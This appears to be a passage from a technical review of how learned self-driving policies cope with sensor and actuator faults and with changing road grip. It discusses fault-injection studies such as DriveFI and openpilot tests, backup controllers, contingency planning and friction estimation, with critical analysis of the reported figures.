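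The results are preliminary and appear mostly as charts. With faulty sensors, the policy completed fewer missions and committed more violations, and its performance varied more between test scenarios. Delays between the network and the actuators greatly increased violations. The simulation ran at 15 frames per second, so a delay of 30 frames made each command arrive 2 s late. This is a very severe fault, since the Gran Turismo Sport policy already collided often with a delay of 0.15 s.

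Piazzesi, Hong and Ceccarelli (2022), in *Attacks and Faults Injection in Self-Driving Agents on the Carla Simulator*, give more exact figures for faults inside a network. They tested a camera-based policy, overwriting values in its network at every simulation step. Each row of the table covers 20 runs, five on each of four routes.

| Fault | Range of false values | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
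| One neuron | ±1,000 | 4 of 20 |
| One neuron | ±10,000 | 0 of 20 |
| One neuron in every layer | ±50 | 5 of 20 |
| One neuron in every layer | ±100 | 0 of 20 |
| One weight | ±1,000 | 16 of 20 |
| One weight | ±10,000 | 16 of 20 |

Without faults, the policy completed 96 of 120 runs in the same two towns. A false weight therefore made little difference, while a false neuron value usually ended in a collision. Piazzesi and colleagues suggest that a network has so many weights that many of them hardly matter. This is plausible, but the result is a little surprising because a convolutional network reuses each weight across the whole image. The researchers had to write their own method for choosing which weights to alter, and a quirk of that method could have contributed to the result.

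These values are far outside the tool's default range of ±1, but real hardware faults can produce values just as extreme. Computers often store a number in 32 bits, and the effect of a random bit flip depends mostly on which bit it hits. Flipping the last bit of 0.5 changes it by 0.00000006, while flipping the highest exponent bit changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

### How DriveFI searched 98,400 faults

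After AVFI, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues built a new tool, DriveFI, and used it to test two industrial driving systems, NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo (*ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2019). Both systems use separate modules to detect objects, plan a path and control the car, so neither is a single learned policy, although neural networks do much of the perception.

In 2,400 experiments on NVIDIA's driving system, researchers introduced random faults into the graphics processor's calculations. About 1.9% of the faults silently changed a driving command and 7.35% made the software crash or freeze, but none led to a safety hazard. The system recalculates its commands many times per second, smooths them and combines data from several sensors, so a wrong value usually disappears before the car has moved far.

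Even faults that lasted longer were often harmless. When Jha and colleagues corrupted the throttle command in NVIDIA's system for 30 consecutive frames (about 4 s), the system compensated by braking. In an Apollo run, however, 30 frames of full throttle came when the car no longer had time to stop.

To find dangerous single faults, the researchers defined 41 fault types, such as full throttle or the disappearance of a detected object. One Apollo scenario had 2,400 frames, which gives 41 × 2,400 = 98,400 possible faults. At 9 minutes per simulated drive, trying them all would have taken 615 days for that scenario.

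DriveFI instead predicts which faults are worth simulating. It starts from a safety margin:

δ = d_safe − d_stop

Here d_safe is the distance to the nearest obstacle in the car's path, and d_stop is the distance the car needs to stop when braking as hard as is comfortable. The same definition applies sideways, where lane boundaries also count as obstacles. A fault is critical if δ is positive without it and zero or negative with it.

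The prediction comes from a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which arrows show what influences what. Its arrows follow the data flow of the driving system, from perceived objects to planned commands to the car's motion, over three successive time steps. The search runs as follows:

1. Simulate the scenario once without faults and record every variable.
2. For each frame and each fault type, set one variable to its false value and keep the recorded values of all variables that it cannot affect.
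3. Let the Bayesian network predict the car's most likely speed, heading and steering angle at the next step.
4. Calculate the new stopping distance and δ.
5. Simulate only the faults for which δ is no longer positive.

In the second step, DriveFI has to treat the false value as an intervention instead of an observation. In recorded driving, a high throttle usually goes with an empty road, so a model that treated the value as an observation would infer that the road was clear, although a fault that opens the throttle does not clear the road. The network therefore leaves out the usual causes of the corrupted variable and calculates only its effects.

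Whether a throttle fault causes a crash can depend on when it occurs. Jha and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 33.5 m/s. Another car cuts in, reducing the margin from 20 m to 2 m, and the fault then raises the throttle from 0.2 to 0.6. If comfortable braking is 5 m/s², an unintended speed increase of 0.3 m/s uses up the remaining 2 m. Before the cut-in, it would have taken an increase of about 3 m/s to use up the margin.

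In under 4 hours, DriveFI found 561 critical faults across three Apollo scenarios. Simulating these faults took another 54 hours, and 460 of them (82%) caused hazards. About 95% of the hazards involved a pedestrian, and the rest were lane violations. The dangerous faults occurred in only 68 of 7,200 frames, mainly when the system first registered a pedestrian or began to brake. One scenario had no dangerous faults because all the other traffic was in another lane.

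Jha and colleagues report a speedup of 3,690 times, which is 615 days of exhaustive testing divided by 4 hours of searching. The 4 hours leave out 54 hours of simulation, but they cover three scenarios, while the 615 days cover only one. Correcting for both gives a speedup of about 760 times, not counting the runs that supplied training data for the Bayesian network. An exhaustive test would also have found any dangerous faults that the network missed, and nobody knows how many there were.

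The comparison with random injection is less fair than it looks. The researchers report no hazards in 5,000 random experiments, but 460 of the 3 × 98,400 possible faults caused hazards, or about one in 640, so 5,000 random draws from the same list should have included about eight. The random experiments must have used mostly milder faults or safer scenes, as the experiments with 2,400 processor faults in NVIDIA's system evidently did.

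The study also counted any approach to within 1 m of an obstacle as a hazard, so a hazard was not necessarily a crash. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that the motion model used to select the faults leaves out skidding. On a road with a friction coefficient of 0.18, the tires can brake at only 1.8 m/s², so a car at 33.5 m/s needs over 300 m to stop, compared with 112 m when braking at 5 m/s². A search for dangerous faults on ice would have to include the reduced grip when calculating d_stop.

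### Faults derived from a hazard analysis

A tester can also look for dangerous moments without a trained model. Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh (2018), in *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent*, studied openpilot, a driver-assistance program that keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead. They began with possible accidents, such as a rear-end collision, and worked backward to the commands that could cause them and the situations where those commands would be unsafe.

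Accelerating, for example, is unsafe when the car is already close to the one ahead and closing in. The researchers measured closeness by headway time, the gap divided by the car's speed, with a safe value of about 2 to 3 s. When such a situation arose, their program corrupted the radar, the camera or the car's own speed and steering sensors. For comparison, they started the same number of faults at random times.

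| | Guided | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 5,640 | 5,640 |
| Faults that took effect | 3,678 | 5,640 |
| Hazards | 1,316 | 1,634 |
| Hazards per fault that took effect | 35.8% | 29.0% |
| Hazards per experiment | 23.3% | 29.0% |
| Hazards without a warning to the driver | 402 | 877 |

Rubaiyat and colleagues conclude that guidance improves the coverage of hazards. This is true per active fault, but random injection found more hazards per experiment. In about a third of the guided experiments, the chosen situation never arose, so the fault was never activated. These wasted experiments could be avoided by checking in a run without faults whether the situation occurs.

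The randomly timed faults also lasted longer, continuing until the end of the run, while guided faults ended when the dangerous situation did. This probably explains why random errors in the radar readings caused hazards in 54% of cases with random timing but only 36% with guidance. Simulated rain in the camera image caused hazards more often with guidance, in 93% of cases compared with 68% with random timing.

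The camera results are weak evidence about openpilot itself, because its vision software was not open source and the researchers tested a lane detector they had built instead. The warning results are more informative. When openpilot warned the driver, the warning came on average 2.7 to 6.1 s before the hazard, depending on the scenario, which is longer than the 1.8 s or so that a typical driver takes to react to a visual warning. But in the guided tests, 30.5% of hazards occurred without any warning.

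Newer work uses language models to design faults. *FaultGene* (2026) describes a generator that writes fault tests for CARLA. For a network that steers from camera images, 94% of the generator's tests compiled, compared with 71% for a language model without the same fine-tuning. These figures describe the quality of the tests, not how well the car handled them.

### Why a simple program outlasted a neural network

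The tests above corrupt sensor readings, but a sensor can also stop returning them. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, blocked the TORCS sensors for engine speed and the car's position across the track. At each step, a blocked sensor returned an empty reading with a fixed probability.

Researchers compared a neural policy with a short program that a search algorithm had generated to imitate it. The table shows how far each drove before crashing.

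| Track | Probability of an empty reading | Neural policy | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 | 50% | 21 m | 1,976 m |
| CG-Speedway-1 | 90% | 17 m | 200 m |
| Aalborg | 50% | 71 m | 1,477 m |
| Aalborg | 90% | 20 m | 287 m |

The program should have been at a disadvantage. It uses only these two sensors, whereas the neural policy receives 29 and still had 27 working ones. Verma and colleagues did not test why it did better, but its steering rule for CG-Speedway-1 suggests an explanation:

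steering = −0.86·pₜ − 0.09·(pₜ + pₜ₋₁ + … + pₜ₋₄) + 46.51·(pₜ₋₁ − pₜ)

Here pₜ is the latest position across the track, with 0 at the center. The first term steers back toward the center, the second corrects an offset that persists over the last five readings, and the third resists sideways motion.

Suppose an empty reading counts as zero and the true position is 0.01. When the reading drops out, the last term jumps to 0.47, nearly half of full steering. When the reading returns, the term jumps to −0.47, and the two jumps roughly cancel. A gap of any length causes only one jump in each direction. The other two terms only weaken, because zero is the reading for a centered car, which needs no correction. Missing readings thus act much like random steering noise, which mostly averages out.

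A neural network won't necessarily respond this mildly. Its training probably never included a moving car with an engine speed of zero, so its output could be almost anything. On CG-Speedway-1, the network drove nearly as far with 90% of readings missing as with 50%, which suggests that a few empty readings were enough to make it crash. Its steering was also much more erratic than the program's before any sensor failed, with a standard deviation of 0.60 against 0.13 on that track.

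The program was steadier but slower, taking 61.6 s per lap on CG-Speedway-1 compared with 54.3 s for the neural policy. Its lower speed can't explain the whole difference in steadiness, however, because a car that crashes after 21 m has barely left the start.

The result shows a weakness of this network more than of neural policies in general. Verma and colleagues give a single distance for each case and don't state how many runs it represents. They also didn't train the network with missing readings or try the obvious repair of reusing the last valid reading. With half the readings missing, that reading would be only one step old on average. With 90% missing, it would be nine steps old, and the repair would work less well at high speed.

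### What a blowout test would need

There is little evidence on how learned policies drive physically damaged cars, and the closest recent studies change something other than the car's physical condition. In a CARLA test from *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), the brakes and tires worked normally, but a fault hid an obstacle from a learned agent. The agent hit the obstacle in every run, while versions with a separate safety layer never did.

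*MVAdapt* (2026) adapts a driving policy to vehicles of other sizes and turning radii. In one example, it steered a Tesla Cybertruck past another car on a route where a competing method stopped about 66% of the way along. But the policy receives the vehicle's physical properties as an input, and nobody would know the new values after a crash.

Researchers who work with real cars have a practical reason to avoid damage. In *ReBound* (2026), a policy learns to drive on a physical track, and a second controller frees the car after each collision. The method relies on these collisions damaging neither the car nor the track.

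BeamNG already has most of what a blowout test requires. An experimenter could train a policy on intact cars, then compare runs that start from the same point in the middle of a drive and differ only in whether one tire is flat. The experimenter should first run a scripted drive to check that the intended tire is flat and to measure how far the car drifts without steering correction.

The timing of the blowout would matter as much as the damage. If a flat front tire adds 1,000 N of drag to a 1,400 kg car whose wheels are 1.54 m apart, it creates a turning moment of 770 N·m. With axles 2.7 m apart, a sideways force of about 285 N at each axle cancels this moment. That is only 4% of what two intact front tires can supply on a dry road, so a policy should manage the blowout fairly easily on a straight road. In a fast curve, the outer front tire carries much of the cornering load, and losing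 it could leave the car with too little grip to stay on the road. A fair test would choose the time of the blowout and the wheel at random and report results for straights and curves separately.

Tests of actuator failures also need to separate hard cases from impossible ones. A policy that detects weak brakes in time can still brake earlier or steer around an obstacle. As with icy routes in Fail2Drive, an expert that receives the exact fault would show which cases are solvable.

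Goal probability would be a misleading score here, because a sensible driver with a burst tire stops at the side of the road and never reaches the goal. The test should count a controlled stop as a success. If the steering is stuck, no policy can follow the next curve, so a fair test would measure how much speed the car loses before it leaves the road.

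## Backup controllers and online adaptation when grip changes

Researchers can't train a policy on every hazard in advance, so they also look for ways to protect it in conditions outside its training. A backup controller can take over, a second policy can handle emergencies, a camera can warn of snow, or the car can estimate its grip while it drives. The role of machine learning differs among these approaches.

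| Approach | Learned part | What the system has to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Policy repair | The policy, which trains on the backup controller's interventions | An approaching violation of a safety rule |
| Contingency policy | The main policy and the emergency policy | Behavior that differs from the training conditions |
| Anticipation | The model that labels camera images | Snow or water on the road ahead |
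| Grip estimation | The tires' limits, or a model of the car's motion | A change in the car's response to commands |

### Repairing a policy after a skid

In *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2020) trained a neural policy in CARLA to imitate a person who drove on empty roads at 8 m/s. The policy also handled the test roundabout. When the researchers then reduced the friction to zero on one patch of the roundabout, the car slid out of its lane, and the policy kept driving outside it.

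They paired the policy with a backup controller, whose rule was that a car outside its lane must return within 5 s. The backup controller works with a simple bicycle model of the car:

1. It simulates the policy several steps ahead. If the predicted path is safe, the policy stays in control.
2. If the path is unsafe, it checks whether any later commands could still keep the car safe after the policy's current command. If so, the car executes that command.
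3. If not, it replaces the command with one that leaves a safe way out. When the model offers no safe way out at all, it uses the least harmful command it has found.

The backup controller brought the car back into its lane but slowed it to 1.2 m/s. Its calculation took 0.39 s on average, 13 times the interval between commands, while the neural network took 0.0003 s. A simulator can be paused during the calculation, but a real car at 8 m/s would travel about 3 m in that time.

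Policy repair uses the interventions as training data, so that the policy eventually no longer needs the backup controller. In naive repair, the policy trains on everything it and the backup controller did, and the cycle repeats until the backup controller stops intervening. This took five rounds in the roundabout. The weakness is that the policy copies the backup controller's driving style as well as its safe behavior.

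The alternative is to change the original policy π₀ as little as possible. Starting from a naively repaired policy, the method looks for safe paths on which the new policy π would act more like the old one. It minimizes

½ Σ ‖π₀(xₜ) − π(xₜ)‖²

over the states xₜ along the path, subject to the safety rule. The policy then trains on the improved paths, and the method repeats the process. For example, suppose the original policy steers 2 degrees in some state, the backup controller steered 10, and 5 would have been enough. Naive repair teaches the policy to steer 10 degrees, whereas minimal repair moves toward 5.

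| Driver | Average speed | Lowest speed | Average distance from lane center | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy, full grip | 8.0 m/s | 7.1 m/s | 0.27 m | 11.9 s |
| Original policy, slippery patch | 8.0 m/s | 5.2 m/s | 1.7 m | 12.6 s |
| Original policy with backup controller | 7.1 m/s | 1.2 m/s | 0.81 m | 13.6 s |
| After naive repair | 7.5 m/s | 2.4 m/s | 1.1 m | 13.2 s |
| After minimal repair | 7.9 m/s | 5.2 m/s | 0.63 m | 12.4 s |

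Both repaired policies recovered from the slide without help. They differed most clearly when the researchers removed the slippery patch. The naively repaired policy still steered inward where the slide used to happen, crossing the inner lane boundary before returning, while the minimally repaired policy kept the car in the middle of the lane.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that the naive repair overfitted. This is plausible because the state in this experiment included the car's position but nothing about the road surface, so a policy could learn to steer inward at a certain place instead of in response to a slide. Minimal repair might also have overfitted to some extent, since it was tested on the same patch used for the repair. Moving the patch to another part of the roundabout would show whether the policy had learned to recover from slides in general.

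They also derive a bound on the harm that interventions can do. If each step costs between 0 and 1 and a drive lasts H steps, the backup controller adds at most

ε₁H + ε₂(H − 1) + ε₃H(H − 1)/2

where ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ are the probabilities of at least one, two and three interventions per drive. They take the last term, which grows with the square of H, as a sign that frequent interventions can badly degrade performance. But a whole drive can't cost more than about H anyway. In a 400-step drive, the last term alone exceeds this limit once 0.5% of drives have three or more interventions, and from then on the bound says nothing.

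The backup controller can also have an inaccurate model of the road. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, warns that safety can fail when neither the policy nor the backup system has a model of a hazard such as an icy road. An inaccurate model probably did little harm in the roundabout, because no command has any effect at zero friction and the car could recover only after it left the patch and regained grip. On a long stretch of ice, a backup controller that assumed normal grip would plan maneuvers the tires couldn't carry out.

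The review also describes how a safety filter that corrects every error during training may keep the policy from learning to drive robustly, because the policy doesn't experience the consequences of its errors. Policy repair may help with this problem.

### A second policy for emergencies

*Safer Autonomous Driving in a Stochastic, Partially-Observable Environment by Hierarchical Contingency Planning* (2022) trains two policies, whereas repair produces one that has to handle every situation. The task is a left turn across oncoming traffic, and the policies control only the car's acceleration. In training, every oncoming driver is aggressive and ignores the turning car. In the tests, some drivers slow down to let it through, which disrupts the timing of a policy that has learned to pass between cars at constant speed.

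The main policy learns to cross as quickly as possible without a collision. The contingency policy has the same goal but loses reward if its speed profile resembles the main policy's, which pushes it toward slower driving. Half of its training episodes begin in situations the main policy has reached, so it practices taking over mid-maneuver.

A planner chooses between the two policies at every step. It uses the traffic so far to estimate how aggressive each driver is, simulates both policies under that estimate, and selects the safer one. The planner isn't learned and relies on a simple model of the other drivers.

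Each step costs 0.1 points, so the scores for successful runs convert directly into crossing times:

| Controller | Success rate | Steps in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Main policy alone | 49.6% | 12.0 |
| Contingency policy alone | 95.4% | 14.7 |
| Planner with both policies | 100% | 12.4 |

The contingency policy is about a fifth slower than the main policy but succeeds much more often, and the planner recovers most of the lost time. The main policy's figure of 12.0 steps overstates its performance because it excludes the half of the runs in which it failed. If each failed run counted as a collision at −5 points, the policy's average score would drop from −1.2 to −3.1 or lower.

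Practice at taking over mattered a lot. Without it, the contingency policy succeeded in 88.5% of cases and the combined system in 89.0%. The perfect score comes from 200 sampled traffic situations, so by the 3/n rule the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. All results come from a single random seed.

A loss of grip would be harder for this system to handle. The planner needs a model of both kinds of driver to choose between the policies, so it would also need a model of ice. Even then, a slower policy helps mainly if it takes over before the car reaches the ice. *Automatically Learning Fallback Strategies with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios* (2022) describes a related way to collect alternatives, by keeping and training the second-best strategies that a policy discovers, but leaves switching between them to later work.

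### Setting limits from a camera image

A human driver who sees snow slows down before the tires lose grip. *VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this in CARLA. A vision-language model, which takes an image and a written instruction and answers in text, labels the road as dry, wet or snowy. It also labels the weather, time of day and lighting. A fixed table converts the road label into a friction coefficient of 0.8, 0.4 or 0.2.

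The vision-language model doesn't steer. Its labels set the limits for a conventional MPC controller, which may plan only commands that respect the friction circle, a safe following distance and the lane boundaries. The controller also pays a penalty for entering curves too fast:

max{0, v²|κ| − ημg}²

Here κ is the curvature of the road ahead and η is the share of the grip the controller may plan to use for cornering. If the label changes from dry to snow, μ drops to a quarter of its dry value, which halves the speed at which the penalty begins. Because the penalty covers the road ahead, the car brakes before the curve. The friction-preview policies at the lane closure had similar information but didn't slow down in advance.

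The clearest test was a drive on snow with no car ahead. The base controller had no adaptive limits, and the fixed-limit controller assumed dry grip throughout.

| Controller | Completed runs | Average lane error | Average smallest distance to lane edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base controller | 6 of 18 | 0.06 m | −0.07 m |
| Fixed limits | 6 of 18 | 0.05 m | −0.14 m |
| VLM-CASE | 18 of 18 | 0.20 m | 0.18 m |

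The 18 runs are six combinations of map and target speed, each repeated three times. Both failing controllers completed the route at the lowest speed on each map and left the lane at every higher speed. Because all three repeats of each combination ended the same way, the comparison is closer to two out of six combinations completed against six out of six.

The failing controllers had smaller lane errors because a run ended as soon as the car left its lane. Their averages cover mostly the easy driving before the first difficult curve, while the average for VLM-CASE covers the whole route. The distance to the lane edge shows the failure, since a negative value means the car crossed the line.

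Yang and colleagues point out this counting effect, but it may not explain the whole gap. The base controller's six completed runs also covered full routes, and the reported spread implies that their average error was below 0.1 m. On the wet road, where every run succeeded, VLM-CASE's error was also slightly larger, at 0.032 m against 0.026 m for the base controller. VLM-CASE may hold the lane a little less precisely in exchange for staying within the available grip.

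In a harder test on snow, a car ahead braked suddenly to a stop. VLM-CASE completed all 18 runs, the fixed-limit controller completed 9, and the base controller completed 1. A version that adapted only to friction also completed all 18, while one that adapted only to visibility completed 9. The success rate on snow therefore depended on the correct friction value, and the other labels did not improve it.

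The fixed-limit controller also shows the effect of a wrong label. It has the same safety rules as VLM-CASE but always assumes a dry road, and in tests without a car ahead it did no better on snow than the base controller. The formal guarantee holds only if the friction value is right. After training on CARLA images, the model labeled the road surface correctly in 99.4% of test images from the same simulator, compared with 84.5% before. Real roads would be harder to label. The model has no label for ice, and black ice can look like wet or dry asphalt. If the model labeled a road with μ = 0.1 as snow, the car would need twice the stopping distance that the controller allowed for.

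Each test run had a single road surface, so detection speed matters less in these tests than it would on a road where the surface changes. The model updates its labels every 2 s and takes 1.18 s to process an image. If snow comes into view just after the camera takes a picture, the new limit can arrive 3.2 s later. A car at 90 km/h, the top target speed in the tests, covers 80 m in that time and then needs 160 m to stop at μ = 0.2.

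### Estimating grip from the tires

*Steering of Autonomous Vehicles Based on Friction-Adaptive Nonlinear Model-Predictive Control* (Berntorp, Quirynen and Di Cairano, 2019) notes that commands safe on asphalt can destabilize a car on a slippery surface, so the controller has to estimate or at least detect the surface while driving. The controller in *Online Constraint Optimization-Based Indirect-Adaptive Robust Control for Autonomous Vehicles with Unknown Friction* (Zhou, Chang and colleagues, 2026) does this without a neural network or training data.

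The controller measures how much faster the rear wheels turn than the car moves, and compares this slip with the car's acceleration. For a given slip, a tire near its limit pushes less than one with plenty of grip. A least-squares method infers the tires' maximum force from this difference, adjusting its estimate to reduce the prediction error. A planner uses that maximum to recalculate the car's speed and path 50 times per second.

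Gentle driving reveals little about grip, as a calculation with their tire model shows. Suppose the rear tires of a 1,500 kg car carry 6,000 N and slip enough to produce 1,000 N of force if grip were unlimited. They actually produce 945 N at μ = 1 and 826 N at μ = 0.3, so the car's acceleration differs by only 0.08 m/s², which a slight slope could also cause. At three times the slip, the forces are 2,530 N and 1,640 N, and the accelerations differ by 0.6 m/s².

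Too much slip also makes the estimate unreliable, because once a tire slides fully, more slip brings no more force and the equations behind the estimate no longer apply. A monitor tracks how steeply force rises with slip. If the slope gets too low, the monitor pauses the estimation and moves the assumed grip toward the lowest permitted value. It does this gradually because a sudden change could leave the planner without a solution if the car is already driving faster than the new limit allows.

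The test was a simulated 2.4 km lap. After 23 m of dry road, the car crossed sections with friction coefficients of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.4. The adaptive controller started with a friction estimate of 1.0. Three other controllers used a similar planner with a fixed friction value.

| Controller | Assumed μ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 1.0 at the start, then estimated | Lap in 153.2 s |
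| Dry | 1.0 | Crash after 200 m |
| Wet | 0.6 | Crash after 262 m |
| Icy | 0.3 | Lap in 202.7 s |

The dry and wet controllers both crashed in the first slippery section. The icy controller was safe everywhere because its assumed grip matched that of the most slippery section, but it took 32% longer than the adaptive one. The two controllers that finished had nearly the same largest sideways error, at 0.77 and 0.78 m, so the adaptive controller was faster without being less precise.

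The adaptive controller entered the first section with the same wrong friction value as the dry controller, but corrected it in time. However, the lap began at only 12.4 m/s, and a sharp drop in grip midway through a fast curve would leave much less time for correction. Zhou, Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate can lag behind the true value. They also didn't test a planner that received the true friction in every section, which would have shown how much time the controller lost by estimating it.

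The estimator cannot return a friction coefficient below 0.2. Svendenius measured 0.08 to 0.16 on ice, so the planner would still overestimate the grip there, by up to a factor of 2.5. The estimator also treats the tire's stiffness as known, although in those measurements it was much lower on ice than on asphalt. This error would probably make the friction estimate too low, which would make the car slower but not less safe.

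### A neural model trained on real ice

Nathan Spielberg and colleagues at Stanford had already used learning to handle changing grip on a real car. Their neural network uses a short history of the car's motion and commands to predict how the car will move, and a conventional controller uses those predictions to steer. The network receives no friction value but can infer the surface from this history, much as SPARC infers a car's properties.

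According to Stanford News' *Stanford autonomous car learns to handle unknown conditions*, the network trained on 200,000 paths from a physics model and on recordings of real drives at Thunderhill Raceway in California and an icy test track near the Arctic Circle. Popular Science's *Before self-driving cars can get safer, they need to push their limits* adds that the car drove on ice and snow autonomously and with a human at the wheel.

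On the real Thunderhill track, the car drove about as well with the network as with a physics-based controller that had information about the conditions. In simulation, the network did better at both high and low friction, and its advantage was largest when a test mixed the two. A slide in *IROS 2022 Spielberg Invited Talk* (Spielberg, 2022) suggests this is because the physics model used one average set of parameters for the mixed data. A model with an average friction of, say, 0.6 would underestimate grip on asphalt and greatly overestimate it on ice.

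The 2019 track results are from high-friction asphalt, and the data from real ice was used only for training. Spielberg later reported that MPC with a neural vehicle model raced on ice within 20 cm, which is much stronger evidence that the approach works on a slippery road.

The researchers stress that the network performs poorly in conditions missing from its training data. A least-squares estimator can adjust to any friction coefficient within its bounds, but a network trained on asphalt, snow and ice may predict badly on wet leaves or with a burst tire. A conventional controller that relies on a wrong prediction gets no signal to slow down.

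### When no safe action is left

A car that enters an icy curve with a 50 m radius at 16 m/s, where μ = 0.18 limits it to 9.4 m/s, will leave the curve whatever the controller does. If the approach is dry, the car can slow to the safe speed in about 9 m, but it has to brake before it reaches the ice.

An estimator based on the tires cannot detect the ice until the first wheel touches it, and neither can a network that infers grip from recent motion. By then the car is in the curve. A backup controller with a dry-road model predicts a safe path until the slide begins. A camera system with the timing of VLM-CASE could warn the car early enough, but with its longest delay it would have to recognize the ice from about 60 m away.

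Alsterda, Brown and Gerdes (2019) demonstrated the problem in *Contingency Model Predictive Control for Automated Vehicles* with a real Volkswagen on a winter test surface. The car took a left turn at 5 m/s with a controller set for snow with a friction coefficient of 0.25, but the turn was polished ice. The car slid through the road boundary and recovered only when it reached snow on the other side. They conclude that no maneuver could have kept the car safe once it was on the ice.

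Their alternative, in which nothing is learned, plans two paths at every step. One follows the road on snow, and the other has to stay within the road boundaries if the surface turns out to be ice with μ = 0.10. Both plans must begin with the same command:

u₀ (snow plan) = u₀ (ice plan)

The car can therefore never take a step that makes sense only if there is no ice. In the test, it swung wide before the turn and steered in early, which made its path gentler. It overran the road edge by only 20 cm. Planning both paths took 11 ms on average, compared with 4.5 ms for one.

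The overrun remained partly because this controller could only steer. By the cornering formula, slowing from 5 to 3.2 m/s would have let the car turn as tightly on the ice as it could on the snow at 5 m/s. Alsterda and colleagues agree that slowing down may have been the simplest solution.

*SCRAMPPI* (2026) extends the idea by requiring a recovery maneuver from every state in the plan, including the last. It accounts for the car behaving differently in an emergency than in normal driving, as it would on ice, and makes the recovery robust to disturbances within set limits. A learned policy could use such a planner as its backup controller, which would intervene while the road was still dry.

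This kind of planning requires deciding when to expect ice instead of detecting it. A car that prepared for ice on every road would lose time, much as the icy controller did on the simulated lap. On the snowy turn without ice, Alsterda and colleagues' car made the same wide approach, which turned out to be unnecessary.
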